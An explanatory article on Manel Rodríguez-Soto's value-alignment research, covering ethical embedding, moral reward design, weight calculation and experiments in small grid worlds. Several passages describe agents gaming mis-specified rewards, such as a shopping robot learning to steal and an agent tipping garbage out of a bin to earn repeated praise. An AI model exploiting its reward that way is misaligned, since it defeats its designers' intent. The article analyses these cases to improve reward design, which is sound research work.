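# Manel Rodríguez-Soto on instilling moral values in agents through multi-objective reinforcement learning

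## Who Rodríguez-Soto is and the problem he works on

Manel Rodríguez-Soto is a computer scientist at the Artificial Intelligence Research Institute (IIIA-CSIC), a centre of the Spanish National Research Council in Bellaterra, near Barcelona. He works on value alignment, the problem of ensuring that artificial agents act according to human values. With several colleagues he developed ethical embedding, a way to calculate how strongly a designer must reward an agent for moral behaviour so that the behaviour that maximises the agent's total reward is also moral. The method belongs to multi-objective reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which an agent pursues more than one goal at a time.

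IIIA-CSIC, on the campus of the Universitat Autònoma de Barcelona, was founded in 1994 as the successor to a research group active since 1985. Rodríguez-Soto first came there as an undergraduate intern in 2017. He finished a doctorate at the University of Barcelona in 2023 with the thesis *Reinforcement Learning for Value Alignment*. His advisers were Maite López-Sánchez, a professor at that university, and Juan Antonio Rodríguez-Aguilar, a research professor at the institute. Both still write papers with him. The thesis adapts a formal model of a moral value contributed by Marc Serramià, who wrote his own doctorate on choosing norms that fit moral values. Ann Nowé, a specialist in reinforcement learning, hosted Rodríguez-Soto in her laboratory and later worked with him and Roxana Rădulescu to extend the method.

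The thesis won the University of Barcelona's Extraordinary Doctoral Award for 2022–23, according to Rodríguez-Aguilar's website. The two now co-advise a doctoral student, Arnau Mayoral. In December 2026, IIIA-CSIC's *Multiagent Systems* page listed Rodríguez-Soto as a Research Fellow. His publications that year include an article with seven colleagues on ranked sets of moral values and a paper of his own on utility functions. He also works with hospital doctors on the principles of medical ethics.

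### Reinforcement learning in outline

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible over time. For example, an owner might send a household robot to buy a carton of milk. The robot's *state* at any moment is where it is (at the shelf, at the till or on the way home), whether it has the milk and whether it has paid. In each state it chooses an *action*, such as picking up the carton, paying or walking out of the door. After each action the state changes, sometimes partly by chance, and the robot receives a number called the *reward*. A *policy* is a rule that fixes what the robot does in each state. At first the robot acts more or less at random, but over many trips it shifts towards the actions that brought more reward. With a suitable algorithm, it arrives at an optimal policy, one that no other policy beats.

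The standard model of such a learning environment is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of states, actions, the chances of moving from one state to another, and a reward for each action. "Markov" refers to the assumption that what happens next depends only on the present state and action, not on how the robot got there.

Rewards that come later usually count for less. The designer picks a discount factor γ (gamma) between 0 and 1, and the learner adds up the rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on as

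r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

A policy's value is the total discounted reward it earns on average. Suppose that delivering the milk earns a reward of 10, nothing else earns any, and γ is 0.9. A robot that picks up the carton, pays and goes home receives the 10 with its third action, so the reward counts for 0.9² × 10 = 8.1. A robot that goes home without paying receives it with its second action, so it counts for 0.9 × 10 = 9. The optimal policy is therefore to steal. The learning algorithm has worked correctly, and the fault is in the reward, which doesn't take paying into account.

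The designer can repair this by adding a second reward, which is −1 for leaving the shop without paying and 0 for everything else. An MDP that gives several rewards is called a multi-objective MDP, or MOMDP. Each policy now has a *value vector*, which lists its expected total for each objective. Stealing has the value vector (9, −0.9), because the penalty comes on the second action and so is discounted too. Paying has (8.1, 0). Stealing is better for the errand but morally worse, so the robot needs some way to rank the two. The simplest way is a weighted sum, which multiplies the moral total by a weight w and adds it to the other total. Stealing then scores 9 − 0.9w and paying scores 8.1, so the robot pays whenever w is above 1. With a weight of 0.5, it would still steal.

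The word "value" has two unrelated meanings here. A *moral value* is a principle such as honesty, civility or safety. The value in a value vector is an amount of expected reward, so an immoral policy can have a high value, like the thief's policy with its value of 9.

### The technical half of value alignment

The philosopher Iason Gabriel divides value alignment into an ethical question, which morality to encode in machines, and a technical one, how to encode it so that moral behaviour follows. In *Instilling moral value alignment by means of multi-objective reinforcement learning*, Rodríguez-Soto, Serramia and colleagues (2022) adopt this division and concentrate on the technical question. But a moral value has to be defined before it can be written as a reward, so they offer their own definition in response to the ethical question. They also hold that values are facts about what is good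 or bad and what people ought to promote, and so are more than preferences over actions.

They then split the technical question into two steps. The first, reward specification, turns a moral value into a reward function, giving a MOMDP with an individual reward R₀ for the agent's original task and a moral reward Rᵥ. The second, ethical embedding, combines these into a single reward, R₀ + w·Rᵥ, with the weight w large enough that every optimal policy is moral. The agent does all its learning in the resulting single-reward MDP, called the ethical environment. In the milk example, the designer specified a moral reward of −1 for leaving without paying and embedded it with a weight above 1. Either step can fail by itself. The designer might penalize the wrong act, which no weight can fix, or set the weight too low for a correct penalty to change the agent's behavior.

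In his thesis, Rodríguez-Soto argues for changing the environment, whereas most researchers who apply reinforcement learning to ethics try to build a better learner. A learner that receives two separate rewards, one of them moral, needs a more complicated algorithm and may give the moral reward little importance. A designer may also have no control over how somebody else's agent learns. If the environment gives a single, suitably weighted reward, any ordinary algorithm that finds an optimal policy will find a moral one. He borrows the idea from mechanism design, the study of how to set rules and incentives so that self-interested participants reach a desirable outcome.

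Rodríguez-Soto wants mathematical guarantees, and no algorithm based on deep neural networks has been proven to reach an optimal policy. He therefore restricts the thesis to tabular methods, which store a separate number for every state and action. The guarantee covers only agents that maximise the reward the designer supplies, although he presents the approach as robust to third-party agents. An agent with some other source of reward could ignore the new incentives.

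### Why he does not copy human behaviour

Many systems learn their moral reward by observing people. One such method is *policy orchestration*, by Ritesh Noothigattu and colleagues, which *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (2026) presents as representative of the field. It starts from demonstrations of desirable behaviour and uses inverse reinforcement learning to infer a reward that would explain them. It then trains one policy on that reward and another on the ordinary task reward. Rodríguez-Soto and colleagues grant that such methods are convenient, since nobody has to define the right behaviour for every possible situation.

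They object that an agent which learns from human behaviour picks up human habits, which may not be ethical. A car that learned from ordinary motorists, for example, would learn to speed. They also object that learning condenses experience into numbers that contain no explicit moral norms, so there is no rule for anyone to inspect or reason about.

This matters most for norms that allow no exceptions. They take an example from Thomas Arnold and colleagues (2017): a robot sent to buy an object should never decide to steal it. A learner given recordings of shoppers, nearly all of whom pay, could conclude that paying is customary, or that it is worth the wait when the queue is its usual length. Either conclusion could allow theft when the queue is very long, which an absolute norm would forbid.

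The argument is good against observation as the *only* source of moral knowledge. It is weaker as a defence of rewards, because his own method also turns the norm against theft into a number, a penalty big enough to make stealing unprofitable. The advantage of his method is that the norm is written down before it is converted, so people can check it. The method does not settle who writes the norm or how they know what to write.

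In his hospital work, he addresses that question by asking people what a moral value means. With Nardine Osman and Carles Sierra of IIIA-CSIC and doctors from Hospital del Mar in Barcelona, he studies the four standard principles of biomedical ethics: beneficence (doing the patient good), non-maleficence (avoiding harm), autonomy and justice. The practical aim is to help medical staff decide when to follow a protocol and when to break it, as Rodríguez-Soto, Osman and colleagues explain in *Towards Value Awareness in the Medical Field*.

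In *User Study Design for Identifying the Semantics of Bioethical Principles*, Rodríguez-Soto, Osman and colleagues describe several months of discussions with three doctors in 2023 and 2024 about what the principles mean. For beneficence and non-maleficence, the group chose to compare the patient's condition before and after treatment, using variables such as frailty, pain, expected survival and the ability to manage everyday tasks. For autonomy, they arrived at three norms: inform patients unless they prefer not to know, respect their wishes about treatment, and do not pressure them either way. They found no clear norms for justice. Because this reflected the views of only three people, they designed a questionnaire in which many doctors and nurses would judge invented patient cases, and planned to search for the formula that best fits the answers.

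Rodríguez-Soto, Osman and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating the Design of Value-Aligned Clinical Protocols*, add an algorithm that would use such judgements. It estimates how far each treatment promotes or violates each principle, on a scale from −1 to 1. It then keeps the Pareto-optimal treatments, those for which no alternative does better on one principle without doing worse on another, and the clinician chooses among them. The researchers had not yet analysed the algorithm's effects on Hospital del Mar's own protocols.

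In *Bridging the Gap between Value Alignment and Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Rodríguez-Soto, Osman and Sabater-Mir tried a similar procedure on a simulated fire with 400 states and two values, professionalism and closeness to the community. It produced 50 Pareto-optimal protocols for a single starting situation, leaving humans to choose among them. In this later work, Rodríguez-Soto also treats values as preferences between states of the world, a more modest position than his 2022 appeal to moral facts.

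### From the first moral dilemma to the thesis

Ethical embedding grew out of a paper that Rodríguez-Soto wrote with his two advisers, *A Structural Solution to Sequential Moral Dilemmas* (2020). They start from social dilemmas such as the tragedy of the commons, in which everyone ends up worse off if everyone acts selfishly. They model these situations as Markov games, which are MDPs with several agents, and look for Nash equilibria, outcomes in which no agent can gain by changing its policy alone. They define a *sequential moral dilemma* as a Markov game in which moral behaviour is possible but at least one Nash equilibrium is not moral.

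Their example is the Public Civility Game. Two agents cross a small grid to reach their destinations, and a piece of garbage blocks one of them. That agent can shove the garbage aside at once, perhaps hitting the other agent. It can also wait until the other has moved off and then push the garbage away, or push it to a wastebasket. Each agent's individual objective is to arrive quickly and unhurt. Each can expect a discounted total reward of 5.30 if both behave civilly and 5.45 if both behave uncivilly. If only one behaves uncivilly, it gets 6.38 and the other gets 4.37.

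Each agent therefore gets more reward by being uncivil, whatever the other does. These figures also differ from a classic social dilemma in that the agents do slightly better when both are uncivil than when both are civil. Even if they cooperated perfectly in their own interest, they would not clean the street, so a reason to clean it has to come from outside their original rewards.

The authors set a penalty of 10 for throwing garbage at the other agent and a reward of 10 for putting it in the wastebasket. They chose these numbers so that even in its worst case, a civil agent would do better than an uncivil agent in its best case. They then trained agents with Q-learning, a basic tabular algorithm, and ran the experiment 300 times for each of three sets of rewards.

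| Rewards | Average steps to destination | Episodes in which an agent is hurt | Episodes in which garbage ends in the wastebasket |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual reward only | 3.68 | 63% | 13% |
| With the penalty for throwing | 4.05 | 0% | 45% |
| With the penalty and the wastebasket reward | 4.08 | 0% | 100% |

The penalty alone ended the violence but left more than half of the garbage outside the wastebasket. Adding the reward for a praiseworthy act got the rest into the wastebasket and added only 0.03 steps per trip. The world is tiny, and Rodríguez-Soto and his coauthors set the two tens by hand. They note that many other settings would have worked, and that checking their condition takes much more computation in larger games.

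The thesis collects this paper, which shows that a designer can build an ethical environment, and three later ones. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Designing Ethical Environments* (2021) automates ethical embedding with an algorithm. The 2022 paper with Serramià adds reward specification and a proof that the procedure works whenever moral behaviour is possible in the original environment. The last paper, by Eric Roselló-Marín and colleagues (2022), is a case study of a conversational agent that must question video-game players without being disrespectful.

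In the introduction to the thesis, Rodríguez-Soto uses a simplified version of the civility game to show how the weight on the moral reward, w, can be calculated instead of picking numbers by hand. Arriving fast earns a reward of 10 and arriving late earns 5, while the moral reward is 1 for using the bin and −1 for throwing the garbage at the other agent. Civility is the better choice when 5 + w is greater than 10 − w, so w must be above 2.5. The calculation is simple with two policies, but a realistic environment has far too many to compare one by one. The 2021 and 2022 papers give a way to find the weight without comparing them all.

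## Turning one moral value into a reward an agent will follow

In their 2022 paper, Rodríguez-Soto and colleagues wanted a definition of a moral value that would suit people who judge actions by duty, by consequences or by the actor's character. They observe that all three traditions classed good actions as obligatory, bad actions as forbidden, and actions that were neither as permitted. In the twentieth century, philosophers began to discuss *supererogatory* actions, such as charity, which are good but go beyond duty.

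Norms alone cannot account for charity. A norm that makes it obligatory condemns everyone who gives nothing, while a norm that only permits it treats giving as no better than not giving. Scores alone are not enough either, because a bad score does not rule an action out. The 2022 definition therefore makes a moral value a pair (N, E):

- N is a finite set of norms, each of which forbids, permits or obliges an action.
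- E is an evaluation function, which gives an action a score from −1 (strongly against the value) to 1 (strongly in its favour).

A value's norms and scores must be consistent, so a forbidden action must have a negative score and an obligatory action a non-negative one. In the public civility game, civility has one norm, which forbids hitting the other agent with the garbage. Hitting the agent scores −1, and putting the garbage in the bin scores 1. Pushing the garbage aside is allowed if it hits nobody.

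By this definition, an agent behaves ethically if it complies with every norm and acts in the most praiseworthy way possible. In the game, only taking the garbage to the bin meets both requirements.

### The moral reward

The moral reward for taking action a in state s has two parts:

R_N(s, a) = −(the number of norms that the action violates)

R_E(s, a) = E(a) if the score is positive, and 0 otherwise

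Rᵥ(s, a) = R_N(s, a) + R_E(s, a)

An agent violates a norm by doing something forbidden, or by doing something else when an obligatory action is available. Rodríguez-Soto and his colleagues add the norm and praise parts of the reward without weighting them because they consider the two equally important.

The reward ignores negative scores, so the agent receives no penalty for an action that is blameworthy but permitted. The authors do not want to restrict its choices further. This also saves the designer work, because only praiseworthy actions need scores. But every violation then carries a penalty of exactly 1, however serious it is. This makes no difference to an agent that never breaks a norm, but it matters if the agent cannot avoid breaking one.

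Over time, a policy collects a discounted norm total and a discounted praise total. A policy is *ethical* if its norm total is 0 and its praise total is the highest any policy can reach. The soundness theorem states that if at least one ethical policy exists, every policy that maximises the moral reward is ethical.

To see why, suppose the highest possible praise total is 3. The norm total can't exceed 0, so no policy's moral total can exceed 3. An ethical policy reaches 3. Any other policy that reaches 3 must also have a norm total of 0 and a praise total of 3, because neither total can exceed its maximum to offset a shortfall in the other. These totals are averages over many runs, but penalties are never positive, so an average norm total of 0 means the agent has no chance of breaking a norm in any run.

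### Finding the ethical weight

The soundness theorem applies to an agent whose only goal is the moral one. When the agent also has an individual reward, the ethical weight w must be large enough to make every optimal policy *ethical-optimal*, meaning that it does best on the individual objective among the ethical policies. In the civility game, an agent following such a policy takes the garbage to the bin and reaches its destination as fast as that allows.

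The method for finding w comes from Rodríguez-Soto, López-Sánchez and Rodríguez-Aguilar, in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Designing Ethical Environments* (2021), who took the moral reward as given. In the 2022 version, the algorithm has three steps:

1. Compute the convex hull, the set of policies that are optimal for at least one choice of weights.
2. From the hull, take the two value vectors with the highest moral totals.
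3. Find the weight at which these two tie, and choose a weight just above it.

The first step uses Convex Hull Value Iteration, which Leon Barrett and Srini Narayanan published in 2008. Ordinary value iteration keeps one number for each state, the highest total reward the agent can collect from there, and updates these numbers until they settle. Barrett and Narayanan's version keeps a set of value vectors for each state, one for every policy that is best at some weight. If the hull contains n policies, the computation takes on the order of n log n times as long as ordinary value iteration. The 2021 paper reduces the work by computing only the part of the hull that is optimal for weights of the form (1, w).

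The third step is a line of algebra. Write V* and M* for the individual and moral totals of the ethical-optimal policy, and V′ and M′ for those of the runner-up. The ethical-optimal policy scores higher when V* + w·M* is greater than V′ + w·M′, which means that

w > (V′ − V*) / (M* − M′)

The numerator is the individual reward the agent gives up by being ethical, and the denominator is the moral reward it gains. The authors look for the smallest sufficient weight because they want the ethical environment to stay as close as possible to the original.

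### The civility game worked through

In the single-agent version of the game, only the agent on the left learns. The agent on the right walks forward, but at the start it has a 50% chance of standing still. The learner receives a reward of 20 when it is at its destination and −1 otherwise, and the discount factor is 0.7. The convex hull contains three policies. Rodríguez-Soto and colleagues call the middle one "regimented" because it complies with the norm but is not as praiseworthy as it could be.

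| Policy | Individual total | Moral total | Weights for which it is optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unethical | 4.67 | −0.5 | 0 to about 5.2 |
| Regimented | 1.43 | 0.12 | about 5.2 to 7 |
| Ethical | 0.59 | 0.24 | 7 and above |

The individual totals depend on how soon the agent arrives. An agent that arrives with its fourth action receives −1 three times and then 20, for a total of −1 − 0.7 − 0.49 + 0.343 × 20 = 4.67. Arriving two actions later gives 0.59. The moral total of −0.5 is the expected value for an agent whose first action has an even chance of hitting somebody. A reward of 1 for using the bin on the fifth action is discounted to 0.7⁴, or 0.24. The regimented policy's 0.12 is half of that, which would fit an agent that uses the bin in half of the episodes and pushes the garbage aside in the rest.

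With no moral reward, the unethical policy scores highest. As the weight on the moral reward rises, its score falls and the other two scores rise. The unethical and regimented policies tie when 4.67 − 0.5w = 1.43 + 0.12w, at a weight of about 5.2. The regimented and ethical policies tie when 1.43 + 0.12w = 0.59 + 0.24w, at a weight of 7, where both score 2.27. At exactly 7, an agent has no reason to choose one over the other, so the weight must be greater than 7. The authors choose 7.1.

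A designer who compared only the unethical and ethical policies could choose too low a weight. The ethical policy overtakes the unethical one at a weight of about 5.5, but at a weight of 6 the regimented policy scores 2.15 and the ethical one 2.03. The agent would then stop hitting people but would not always use the bin.

To check the result, Rodríguez-Soto and his co-authors trained an agent with Q-learning for 5,000 iterations in the environment with weight 7.1. The agent learned to take the garbage to the bin. Its totals settled in fewer than 1,500 episodes at 0.59 for the individual objective and 0.24 for the moral one, matching the table exactly. They had expected this, since Q-learning finds an optimal policy if it trains for long enough. The run therefore illustrates the theorem in a very small world, but gives little evidence of how the method performs elsewhere.

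The weight for this run should be 7.1 and the moral total 0.24, but the paper gives them as 0.71 and 2.4. The errors probably come from an earlier version of the game in which the moral rewards were 10 and −10, so a weight of 0.71 had the same effect as 7.1 has here. In the 2022 game, a weight of 0.71 would produce an uncivil agent, because the unethical policy would score about 4.3 and the ethical one about 0.8.

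### Why two policies are enough, and why a weight always exists

Rodríguez-Soto, López-Sánchez and Rodríguez-Aguilar prove in *Guaranteeing the Learning of Ethical Behaviour through Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2021) that it is enough to compare the ethical-optimal policy with the runner-up. Because the runner-up is on the convex hull, it is the best policy at some weight. At that weight, it scores at least as high as every policy with a lower moral total. Increasing the weight further raises the runner-up's score more than theirs, so they cannot score higher than it. Therefore, once the weight is high enough for the ethical-optimal policy to beat the runner-up, the ethical-optimal policy also beats all the others.

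This comparison works only if the runner-up comes from the hull. If the civility game had a fourth policy with an individual total of −3 and a moral total of 0.23, that policy would have the second-highest moral total, but the ethical policy would beat it on both objectives. Comparing those two would suggest that any weight is enough, even 0. The first step of the algorithm removes the fourth policy because it is not optimal at any weight.

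The same paper proves that a sufficient weight exists in every finite MDP that has an ethical policy. Every unethical policy has a lower moral total than the ethical-optimal one. Each increase of 1 in the weight raises the ethical-optimal policy's score relative to an unethical policy's by the gap between their moral totals, so above some weight the ethical-optimal policy always scores higher. A finite MDP has a finite number of deterministic policies, which always choose the same action in the same state, so any weight above the largest one needed for any of them is enough for all of them. Policies that choose at random don't change this result, since they cannot beat the best deterministic one.

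The argument could fail with infinitely many policies, because a series of unethical policies might have moral totals closer and closer to the ethical policy's while their individual advantage stayed the same. Each would need a larger weight than the one before, and no single weight would be enough for all of them.

The 2022 paper makes this a completeness theorem: for any finite MDP with an ethical policy, the algorithm returns an environment in which every optimal policy is ethical-optimal. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) uses a simplified version of the approach, with a single function for ethical behaviour, and states the same result under the same condition.

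*Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions* (2026) notes that trying different weights in a weighted sum can only recover policies on the convex hull, so it cannot find a good compromise that lies off the hull. This limitation doesn't affect ethical embedding as long as an ethical policy exists, because the completeness proof shows that the ethical-optimal value vector is always on the hull.

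### When no policy is fully ethical

Both theorems assume that an ethical policy exists. An invented example, not from the papers, shows what can happen without one. A robot collects money for charity and must not pester passers-by. It has only two policies, which do equally well on its individual objective. If it asks politely, its norm total is 0 and its praise total is 0.2. If it pesters people, its norm total is −0.5 and its praise total is 1.

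Neither policy is ethical by the formal definition, since asking politely earns too little praise and pestering breaks a norm. The moral totals are 0.2 for asking politely and 0.5 for pestering, so the agent learns to pester. A larger ethical weight strengthens that preference because it multiplies the difference between the two totals.

Separate weights for norms and praise would solve the problem here, because asking politely scores highest if the norm weight is more than 1.6 times the praise weight. In 2021, Rodríguez-Soto and colleagues began with two separate moral weights, then proved that the two can be equal without loss of generality if an ethical policy exists. They also wrote that separate rewards for norms and praise prevent an agent from accumulating praiseworthy acts while disregarding norms, but the example shows that they do not prevent this if the rewards have the same weight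 and no ethical policy exists.

Rodríguez-Soto and his co-authors defend the condition with the maxim "ought implies can", which means that nobody can demand ethical behaviour from an agent incapable of it. The maxim is sound, but the condition requires more than the ability to behave ethically. The charity robot can comply with its only norm and then collect as much as politeness allows, which most people would call ethical. But the formal definition compares the praise it earns with the most that any policy could earn, including policies that break norms.

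The published algorithm does not check the condition. It treats the policy with the highest moral total as the ethical one, which in this example would be pestering. A designer could add a check by solving the environment once for praise alone and once for the full moral reward. An ethical policy exists exactly when the two best totals are equal. For the charity robot they are 1 and 0.5, so the check would show that no ethical policy exists.

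Rodríguez-Soto and his co-authors also set aside true moral dilemmas, in which every option breaks a norm, by assuming that a moral value contains no contradictory norms. They borrow the computer scientist Stuart Russell's point that a true dilemma has good arguments for every option, so a machine that chooses wrongly does no more harm than a human would. This may excuse the choice, but one unavoidable violation makes a norm total of 0 impossible, and the theorem's guarantee then no longer covers anything else the agent does.

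The reward formula can even create dilemmas between compatible norms. An agent takes one action at a time and receives a penalty whenever it passes over an available obligation. If two obligatory actions are available at once, it receives a penalty for the one it doesn't take first, even if it performs both in turn. The 2021 definition was more lenient because it required only the best norm total that any policy can reach. The soundness theorem's reasoning would work equally well with that definition.

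### Is the definition too strict?

Another objection concerns the demand for maximum praise. In his thesis, Rodríguez-Soto asks why a policy that earns 95% of the possible moral reward should not count as ethical. He replies that if some good actions are optional, the designer can leave them out of the moral value. The 2022 paper argues more generally that a guarantee needs a strict definition, and compares this with game theory, where the main theorems assume that rational agents always maximise their utility.

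The comparison with game theory is fair as an account of how theorems work, but the advice to leave out optional actions is harder to accept. The authors introduced the evaluation function precisely to represent supererogatory actions, which are good but not required. Once a policy must earn the maximum praise to be ethical, those actions are in effect required, and if the designer leaves them out, the agent has no moral reason to perform them. Either way, the definition fails to capture them as good but optional, which it was meant to do. Rodríguez-Soto suggests a more relaxed definition for future work.

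### Creating occasions for praise

An agent rewarded for each good deed may gain by creating the need for more of them. This can't happen in the civility game, which has only one piece of garbage. But suppose the agent could take the garbage out of the bin and receive another reward of 1 for putting it back. With a discount factor of 0.7, repeating this forever would earn a praise total of about 1.96, compared with 1 for using the bin once. Repeating it forever would then be the only ethical policy by the formal definition, and the method would find a weight that made the agent prefer it to going to work.

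The designer could add a norm against taking garbage out of the bin. A single repetition would then bring a net loss, because the agent loses 1 now for a reward that counts for 0.7 one step later. The norm doesn't help if one violation creates several occasions for praise. An agent that tipped two pieces of garbage out of a bin and put them back one by one would still gain −1 + 0.7 + 0.49 = 0.19. A better solution is to reward the agent only for putting away garbage that it did not take out itself, but then the state must record where each piece came from. The definition of a moral value leaves such details to the designer.

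### The agent has to find the optimum

The guarantee concerns optimal policies, so it protects people only if the agent finds one. With the smallest sufficient weight, the ethical policy can score only slightly higher than the alternative. At a weight of 7.1, the ethical policy in the civility game scores 2.294 and the regimented one 2.282, so an agent that stopped learning slightly too early could easily settle for the regimented policy. At a weight of 10, the gap is 0.36, thirty times as large. The larger weight would not change which policies are optimal, because all ethical policies have the same moral total and differ only in their individual totals. A designer who doubts that the agent will find an optimal policy therefore has good reason to set the weight well above the minimum, even though the authors aim for the smallest one.

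The guarantee also doesn't cover behaviour during training, when the agent in the civility game is free to throw garbage at its neighbour. The penalty teaches it to stop only after it has hit someone. This harms nobody in a simulation, but an agent trained on a real street would injure people while it learned.

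## Several values, several agents and larger environments

Passengers want a self-driving car to be safe, but they also want it to be comfortable and to reach their destination. *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for provably incentivising alignment with value systems* (Rodríguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2026) extends ethical embedding to handle such cases, moving from one moral value to a *value system*, a set of moral values ranked by importance. The method first appeared in a 2023 workshop paper by Rodríguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues, *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for guaranteeing alignment with multiple values*.

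### Ranking the values

In the 2023 version, the agent's own task becomes one of the values. The authors call it *achievement*, after one of Schwartz's ten basic human values. Achievement may hold any rank except first, because they believe the end doesn't justify the means. This rule requires only one value above achievement, so a designer could still rank arriving quickly above comfort.

Each value has its own reward, which is positive for praiseworthy actions, negative for blameworthy ones and zero for the rest. The ranking of the values gives a lexicographic order over policies, in which a lower-ranked value counts only to break ties on the higher ones. A policy is ethical if no other policy comes ahead of it in this order.

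The authors illustrate this with a single state, four actions and three values. Here the values run from most to least important:

| Action | Most important value | Second value | Least important value | Total with weights 100, 10, 1 | Total with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 5 | 4 | −46 | 8 |
| 2 | 8 | 1 | −2 | 808 | 7 |
| 3 | 8 | 4 | 3 | 843 | 15 |
| 4 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 253 | 10 |

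Actions 2 and 3 tie on the most important value, and action 3 ranks higher on the second. Weights of 100, 10 and 1 reproduce the whole order. Rodríguez-Soto and colleagues note that 4, 3 and 1 are also enough. Even equal weights put action 3 first, although they move action 2 from second place to last. The weights only need to put the best action first, because an agent that maximises its reward never chooses the others. If the designer swapped the two most important values, action 4 would come first, and the agent would need different weights.

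The single-value method needed the condition that an ethical policy exists. This definition removes it, because some policy always ranks first in a finite MDP. The charity robot that learned to pester people would now ask politely if the designer treated not pestering as a separate value and ranked it above raising money. But "ethical" now means only the best available, so a policy that injures people would count as ethical if every alternative injured more.

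### Finding several weights at once

The algorithm again starts by computing the part of the convex hull that is optimal for positive weights. It then sorts the policies on the hull lexicographically and takes the first as the ethical policy. With several weights to find, one division is no longer enough, so the last step uses linear programming, a standard technique for minimising a weighted sum under linear constraints. Write V* for the ethical policy's value vector, w for the list of weights and w·V* for the weighted total. The program is:

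minimise w·V*

subject to w·V* ≥ w·V + ε for every other policy on the hull

with every weight above 0 and the achievement weight equal to 1

The small positive number ε ensures that the ethical policy scores strictly higher than the alternatives. The proof that suitable weights exist starts at the bottom of the ranking. If the order is safety, comfort, achievement, the first step is to find a weight that puts comfort ahead of achievement and merge those two rewards into one. The second step is to find a weight that puts safety ahead of the merged reward. Each step involves only two rewards, as in the single-value method.

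### The car experiment

In the 2023 experiment, a car crosses a small grid on which two pedestrians choose at random between crossings. The car can stand still or move up, left or right by up to two cells at a time. It receives 14 for achievement when it arrives and −1 at every other step. It also receives −10 for safety if it hits a pedestrian and −10 for comfort if it drives over a bumpy area. Safety ranks first, then comfort, then achievement.

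The hull contains 14 policies. The algorithm returned weights of 1 for achievement, 0.75 for comfort and 0.55 for safety.

| Policy | Achievement | Comfort | Safety | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Achievement only | 10 | −20 | −7.5 | −9.1 |

These totals fit a car that reaches its destination on its fifth action if it pursues only achievement and on its ninth if it behaves ethically. The faster car drives over two bumpy cells and hits an average of 0.75 pedestrians per trip. (One sentence in the paper swaps the comfort and safety penalties. The fractional total must be the one for safety, because only the pedestrians move at random.) An agent trained with Q-learning in the ethical environment settled at the ethical policy's totals, as the theory predicts.

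Safety ranks first but has the smallest weight. Both penalties are 10 before weighting, so in the ethical environment a collision reduces the reward by 5.5 and a bump reduces it by 7.5. If roadworks forced the car to choose between one certain collision and one bump, it would hit the pedestrian. It would also hit a pedestrian to avoid a six-step delay. Neither choice arises on the original grid, where the car can avoid all harm by arriving four steps later. The weights are therefore correct for that grid, but they don't preserve the ranking on a different one.

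The linear program does not prevent this. The ethical policy scores 0 on comfort and safety, so the quantity to be minimised is 6 whatever their weights are. The published weights of 0.75 and 0.55 are therefore only one of many solutions, and weights of 100 and 1,000 would work just as well. A designer could add a constraint that keeps the safety weight far above the comfort weight. On this grid the extra weight would not change the best policy, because no policy has a safety total above 0.

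The program has a more serious fault when some harm is unavoidable. Suppose the ethical policy had a safety total of −1. Increasing the safety weight would then always lower the quantity to be minimised, and would never break a constraint, because no other policy has a better safety total. The weight could grow without limit, so the program would have no solution. Minimising the sum of the weights instead would avoid this.

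Rodríguez-Soto and colleagues report in their 2026 article that the car's ethical behaviour changes with the ranking. The 2023 experiment used only one ranking, but its results show which changes could matter. Swapping safety and comfort would change nothing on that grid, because one policy fully satisfies both. If achievement were ranked below safety but above comfort, the car could drive over bumps to save time, as long as it hit nobody.

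A new ranking is cheap to try because the hull stays the same and the computer repeats only the sorting and the linear program. The hull itself is expensive. To measure the cost, Rodríguez-Soto and colleagues ran the 2023 algorithm 640 times on WalkRoom, an artificial grid with one dimension per objective, in which every move along a dimension costs reward on that objective. They varied both the number of objectives and the size of the grid from 2 to 9. With seven cells per dimension, the average times were:

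| Objectives | States | Time to compute the hull |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2,401 | 6 seconds |
| 5 | 16,807 | 49 seconds |
| 6 | 117,649 | 12 minutes |
| 7 | 823,543 | 4.8 hours |

Each extra objective multiplies the number of states by seven, but computing time grows faster, by factors of about 8, then 14, then 25. The other two steps took a few thousandths of a second each, even with seven objectives. Half of the 64 configurations finished within 10 seconds, and 13 took more than 10 hours. The method can therefore handle a short list of values in a small world, but it soon becomes impractical as the list grows.

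### Several agents and one moral value

When several agents learn together, the best policy for one may depend on what the others do. In *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for designing ethical multi-agent environments*, Rodríguez-Soto, López-Sánchez and Rodríguez-Aguilar (2023) therefore aim for a *dominant equilibrium*, in which each agent's policy is its best choice whatever the others do. This is stronger than a Nash equilibrium, where each policy need only be best while the others keep to theirs. It also lets each agent learn without predicting the others' policies.

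Their theorem concerns games in which every agent has a policy that, whatever the other agents do, scores highest on the moral objective and, among ethical policies, highest on the individual objective. In such a game, there is an ethical weight that makes these policies a dominant equilibrium.

The method calculates the weight by turning the game into a set of single-agent problems. It first finds each agent's ethical policy with the other agents' policies held fixed. Then, with the others fixed to their ethical policies, it uses the single-value algorithm to find the weight each agent needs, and gives every agent the largest of these weights.

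This calculation also requires that any weight making the ethical policies a Nash equilibrium makes them dominant. The condition is meant for situations where a few helpers are enough, such as a child drowning in a pond. In these situations, an agent needs the strongest incentive when the others are already behaving ethically, so a weight that is sufficient in that case is sufficient in every other.

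They test the method on a version of the Gathering Game. Two agents collect apples on a grid of 12 cells, and each needs 10 apples to survive. If both step onto the same apple, the more efficient agent gets it. Agents can also put apples into a shared donation box or take them out. The moral value is beneficence. An agent gets a moral reward of 0.7 for donating a surplus apple while the box has room and −1 for taking one when the agent already has enough. The individual reward is −1 for every step spent below 10 apples, 1 for each apple gathered and −1 for each apple given away.

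After training, the authors ran 50 simulations for each size of box:

| Environment | Ethical weight | Apples, less efficient agent | Apples, more efficient agent | Runs in which both survive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No moral reward | 0 | 8.5 | 34.5 | 40% |
| Box holds 1 apple | 2.2 | 15.5 | 27.5 | 100% |
| Box holds 5 apples | 2.6 | 15.1 | 21.4 | 100% |
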